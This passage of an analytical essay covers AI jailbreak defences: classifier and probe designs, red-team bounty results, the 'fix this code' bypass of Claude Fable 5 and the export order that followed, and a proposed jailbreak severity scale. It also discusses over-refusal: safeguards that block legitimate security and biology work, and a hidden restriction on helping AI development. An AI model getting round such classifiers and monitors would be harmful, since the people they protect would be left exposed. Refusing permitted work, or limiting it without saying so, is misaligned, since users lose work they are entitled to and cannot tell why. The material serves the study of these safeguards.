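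The improved version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Its 0.38-point increase in refusals was 19 conversations out of a sample of 5,000, which is not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the same methods to the prototype's broader set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 86% and 4.4% figures also come from a static test. Some of its prompts were written to get around classifiers, but the researchers had used their jailbreak data to choose the thresholds.

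The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and also concerned chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The conditions favoured the attackers, because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the answer to test it.

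Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the prototype test counted only universal jailbreaks, since a technique that works on some of the questions also reveals a gap. He is right about dangers that a single answer can create. The N-step calculation supports Anthropic's choice for long, difficult processes, but the nine reports that passed more than six questions still matter because an attacker can combine partial techniques.

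### The successor of January 2026

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the separate classifiers by disguising answers or by scattering a request through harmless text. These tricks also made the model less accurate. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two of them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

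Their first change was an exchange classifier, which processes the reply together with the prompt. In the bookshop example, it would process the sentence about the pear along with the instruction that explains the code. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the separate classifiers.

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It checked all traffic and passed about 10% on to the larger classifier. A false positive by the small classifier uses some extra computation but does not cause a refusal, so the researchers could make it very sensitive.

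They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses activations that Claude calculates anyway:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

The list h_t contains Claude's activations at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

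Training the probe was difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, and most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. A simple probe would learn to flag those beginnings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in the loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. Positions with low scores then add little to the loss, so the probe can rate the beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

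In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination works well because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers do.

In the next table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

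| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

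The reduction in compute is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the prizes and questions changed between tests. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Such experts could also find one for the fourth.

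Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but that compares it with the 0.38-point increase measured in early 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes any requests the system correctly flagged, so the share of false positives may be lower. The system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

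### Retraining after a new attack

A separate filter is easier to update than the model it protects. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can learn from one example of a new attack. They took one successful prompt from each of six kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR, ciphers and long multi-turn conversations. A language model summarised how each prompt worked and tried up to 1,000 times to write similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on these variants and harmless prompts.

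Across three protected models, the retrained filter cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for the same kinds of attack on new requests and 93.6% for modified versions of the attacks, such as a cipher with a different code. When the researchers retrained the filter on the six original prompts alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. They adjusted the threshold to keep the number of refusals about the same.

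Peng and colleagues also had a model write text patterns to block the attacks. These worked well on the original attacks but noticeably worse on modified ones. A pattern can stop an exact string as long as the attacker does not change it, but blocking an attack that works in many wordings requires a filter that generalises.

Rapid response starts only after someone notices a successful attack, and the experiment assumed that the developer could detect harmful replies afterwards. The method also assumes that the first few successful attacks do little damage. If a single answer can cause a disaster, retraining comes too late. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how the retraining works may be able to design attacks around it.

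### Jailbreaks against models with filters

Most jailbreak studies test a model without the filters that a commercial service would add. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten attacks on seven models together with six filters. The group, led from CISPA, a German information security research centre, used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on the same topics.

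The first two columns of figures are for these requests without any jailbreak. The last column shows the share of prompts produced by tree search (TAP) against GPT-4o that passed the filter on both input and output.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Tree-search prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 21% |
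| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 28% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 35% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 63% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, and that earlier studies may have overestimated the danger. PromptGuard's results are weak evidence for the first claim, because it also flagged every harmless request. The results for o3 are better evidence, because it let through at most 4% of the prompts from each attack on GPT-4o, though it took about seven seconds per conversation. Some of the prompts that passed would have failed anyway, because the target model refused them or gave a useless answer.

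The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so the false-positive rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% on ordinary traffic. One request that filters wrongly flagged was for a tutorial on how bomb technology had developed over recent decades. The past-tense attack exploits the same difficulty by making harmful requests look like harmless questions about history.

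None of the attackers adjusted their prompts to the filters. The study therefore shows that adding a good filter stops many ready-made jailbreaks, but it did not test the filters against the adaptive searches that broke PromptGuard and others in 2025.

### How long experts need

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI says it had found one for every system it had tested. The times varied greatly. Davies (2025) gives further examples in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work.

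| Comparison | Better protected | Less protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One model, biological misuse and other harmful subjects | About 5 hours | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

According to the summary of the talk, open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of an open model can remove its refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

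AISI attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on safeguards, not to more capable models. In data from a public attack contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

Davies calls expert time a rough measure. The 10-minute result came from an attack that was already public, while the seven-hour result required a new one, so the gap partly reflects how long it takes to invent an attack rather than look one up. But the attackers also improved between the two tests, which may hide some of the progress. A novice would probably need far longer in either case.

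### Monitoring across requests and accounts

Attackers usually fail many times before they succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around 50% when they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each one has about a 7% chance of success, or about 14 failures for each success. A filter that judges every request separately doesn't use the information in those failures.

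In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers but triggered many flags. AISI used accounts that were exempt from suspension, and says that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because better classifiers alone may not stop such attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added measures against this attack.

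Suppose such monitoring leads a service to suspend any account with five flags in a month. An honest user who sends 1,000 requests in that time, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag, gets 0.5 flags on average. If the flags are independent, about one such user in 6,000 would be suspended. If each of an attacker's attempts has a 99% chance of being flagged and otherwise succeeds, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of succeeding before the fifth flag (1 − 0.99⁵).

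The attacker can open more accounts, and would need about 20 on average. The service therefore also has to link accounts to each other, for instance by noticing that several send variations of the same unusual prompt. That requires it to keep and compare more of its customers' conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

False flags are not independent either, because a toxicologist who asks about dangerous chemicals every day may reach five flags in a week. The same problem arises in computer security, where Claude Fable 5's classifiers also blocked legitimate work. A person could review such accounts before the service suspends them. The service could also give verified professionals different limits, but an attacker may then try to pass as one.

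## The export control on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 had been public for three days when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw it. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of its safeguards by rewording a request about program code. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had released two products with the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic relied on its safeguards, above all its classifiers, to keep Mythos-level hacking ability from the public.

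### The order of 12 June

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells administration officials about its report |
| 12 June | The government issues the order, and Anthropic switches off both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
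| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Accounts of the last hours differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies had also called by Friday morning. PBS reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*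 (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but US export rules treat giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees are foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

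### "Fix this code"

Much of what is publicly known about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who was shown the report by Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked several models to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris gave the same account to Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, and told him Anthropic was not paying her.

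Anthropic later reported that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may have been a test script. A script that tests a repair can also demonstrate the exploit, because it usually has to attempt the attack, which should succeed on the old code and fail on the new.

The change of wording makes this a paraphrase attack, though a very mild one. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, and anyone who compares the repaired file with the original can see where the flaw was. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. A model can answer a past-tense question about a crime by giving the history and leaving out the working details, but a code repair that left out the details would be useless to the honest programmer as well as the attacker.

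### The case for the order and the case against it

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, set out the government's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, the bypass was more dangerous because it was simple enough for anybody to repeat.

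Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also objected to the standard the order seemed to set, arguing that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps and that recalling a model because of one such gap would stop all new releases.

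Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They wrote that models of the Mythos class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, so Fable 5 had answered the kind of request such a model is for. As far as she knew, she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so most of the signatories were judging it from her description.

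Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws in the report, but those flaws were either already known or planted, and a known flaw may appear in a model's training data. The tests therefore do not show how Fable 5 would have responded to the same wording on code with a hard, undiscovered flaw, which is where Mythos is supposed to be exceptional. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment that would settle this. People would be given real, unrepaired code containing a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some would try to exploit it using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, and others using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Anthropic's published account includes no such test.

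According to CNAS, Anthropic had already disclosed at launch that AISI had got past Fable 5's safeguards, developing a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security professionals, cites a proof from the same month by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Like the other impossibility results, this proof shows that gaps exist but not how hard they are to find. It also does not address Sacks's complaint, which concerned one reported fault that he said Anthropic would not repair.

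The order may have had other reasons besides the jailbreak. The Council on Foreign Relations reports two theories. Some people believe Anthropic angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others see the order as part of a longer quarrel that began when Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its models.

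### A second jailbreak claim

Shortly after the launch, a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots of answers on subjects including chemistry, explosives and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, saying that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

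The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak. By the usual definition, getting Fable 5 to answer requests it would otherwise refuse may count as one. Anthropic counts only attacks that also get past the separate classifiers and give real help with something very dangerous. Anthropic's definition is more useful for assessing catastrophic harm, but it leaves the company to judge how dangerous the answers were. Its claim that some of the answers came from another model is plausible, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and an outsider could mistake one model's answer for the other's.

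### How the safety margin works

Fable 5 refused to review the code because Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. Suppose that a classifier gives each request x a score s(x) between 0, clearly safe, and 1, clearly dangerous, and applies the rule

block x if s(x) ≥ τ

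A lower threshold τ means a larger margin. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous. With a high threshold, the classifier might block 90 of these and 500 harmless requests. Lowering the threshold might raise those numbers to 99 and 3,000. The larger margin then blocks nine more dangerous requests but also 2,500 more harmless ones, or about 280 harmless requests for each additional dangerous one.

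A margin also makes rewording less effective. If a new wording lowers a dangerous request's score from 0.9 to 0.5, the request gets through when the blocking threshold is 0.6 but not when it is 0.3. Rewording can still move a harmless request out of the margin and past the safeguard, for example by lowering its score from 0.35 to 0.25, but the user then obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and classifies Amazon's finding as one. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal jailbreaks.

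In early July Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
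| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Amazon's finding seems to fall into three of these four categories. Repairing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. But the one exploit demonstration looks like exploit development, which the classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic is therefore a little generous to its own safeguards when it describes the whole episode as routine defensive work, even if every other model could have written the same demonstration.

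The two middle categories are also hard to tell apart. The distinction depends on whether only Fable 5 could find a given flaw, and nobody can judge that until the model has found it. A classifier that sees only a request to check a file therefore can't reliably place the request in the right category. A wide margin is one way to deal with that uncertainty, and Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

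### The new classifier and its cost

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government and trained another classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block adaptive attacks.

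According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes only the general judgement to CAISI. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model.

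The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about this particular technique, which Anthropic blocked, but right that the attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

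When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find every flaw in Amazon's report and write the exploit demonstration. For flaws of that difficulty, the new classifier may therefore do little more than change which model answers. Any real protection comes in harder cases, where Fable 5 would find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

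Anthropic later narrowed some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with a further update, around 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Both percentages are reductions from an unstated starting point, so they don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers still block.

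### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious Amazon's finding was. Software security has had one for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has four axes:

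- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The assessor adds the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if the developer cannot quickly fix the fault, but may not lower it. Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it confirms that a finding belongs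 to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have received a severe rating, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

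Under these rules, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. If the administration is right that the technique gave access to Mythos-level abilities, the finding would score high on capability gain, and probably on discoverability too, since any programmer might type "fix this code". With a shared scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about one quantity, though someone would still have had to measure it.

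CNAS, writing a few days before Anthropic announced its proposal, suggested four axes of its own.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gains? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How available is the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
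| Does it work in one exchange, a conversation or a long agent task? | No separate axis | Depth |

The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it. A government office could run the comparison that was missing in June, though it would need staff who could work within days and access to the models.

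### Weak points of the scale

The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, so ratings fall as other models improve. That makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if every company compares its newest model with its competitors' newest models, attackers' abilities can grow a great deal without any single jailbreak being rated highly. It is also unclear how to count rival models that must themselves be jailbroken. FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards cost less than $300, so an assessor could argue that anything Grok 4.5 can do is already available to attackers.

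Adding the axis scores can also hide differences between jailbreaks. A jailbreak that scores 4 on capability gain and 1 on every other axis totals 7, as does one that scores 1 on capability gain and 2 on every other axis. The first gives experts dangerous new abilities on a few targets, while the second gives modest help that is easier to obtain and use. Assessors can use their discretion to raise the first jailbreak's rating, but the rating then depends on their judgement rather than the formula.

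Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores where a model is used. The same jailbreak matters much more against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS has the same fault. According to the article, many organisations repaired flaws in order of CVSS score, although research found this no better than picking flaws at random. It adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a method that also considers, for example, whether attackers are already using a flaw.

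The companies that wrote the draft have a conflict of interest because they also sell the models it would rate. In June, a low rating would have helped Anthropic get its product back on sale. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws, and the article's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

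A rating also depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme because researchers can report the same jailbreak to other companies and can publish after agreeing the timing. However, the programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

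In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, this system is also modelled on CVSS. Its criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in the July draft, so it may be the draft's successor. If so, the scale has moved from one developer to an association of developers and is still not independent of the industry.

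### False positives, hidden limits and trust

Users complained about Fable 5's classifiers from the first day. According to the experts' open letter, the protections were so aggressive that security professionals joked about them. The Resilient Cyber article describes how its writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when the classifier triggered and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a report on The Executive Brief, a small news site. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests refused by the company's earlier classifiers. For someone who opens ten sessions a week, a rate just under 5% would mean an interruption about every two weeks.

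The average also doesn't show which users get interrupted. Security workers, biologists and doctors ask about sensitive subjects every day, while most other users rarely do. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one businessman's impression, but it shows how a safeguard can push users towards models with weaker safeguards.

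A separate complaint was that Fable 5, at launch, also restricted its help with developing frontier language models without telling users (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Within days, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. In the statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests.

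Automated attacks improve by learning from refusals, so a hidden limit gives them less to learn from. But a user who receives a worse answer without notice cannot tell whether it was caused by a restriction or an ordinary mistake. Although only three requests in 10,000 were affected, anyone working on language models had reason to wonder whether the limit was behind each disappointing answer. With a visible fallback, the user at least knows to ask elsewhere.

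Controlled experiments suggest that the form of a refusal affects how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information without usable details drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals. The users' actual reasons for asking made almost no difference. Falling back to a weaker model is arguably closer to partial help than to a flat refusal, though the experiment did not test it.

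Inconsistent answers have more mixed effects. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues gave 252 people one or more machine-written passages answering the same question. When the passages contradicted each other, readers thought less of the AI's ability but understood the information better, perhaps because the contradictions made them read more carefully. Some loss of trust may therefore be useful if the answers are unreliable. Both experiments measured short-term reactions, so they do not show whether people who get such replies at work stop using a model.

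Fable 5's users also faced drawbacks unrelated to the quality of its answers. Anthropic kept their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admitted was unpopular with customers. A company that had moved its work to Fable 5 in the first three days lost access for more than two weeks because of a fault it had no part in.

### What European law requires

The US order rested on national security powers, and there was no published standard of robustness for a model to meet. By contrast, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and have measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate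 and leaves the technical detail largely to standards.

High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and safety components of certain regulated products. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, but a bank that used a language model to assess credit would have to comply. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for regulated products. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.
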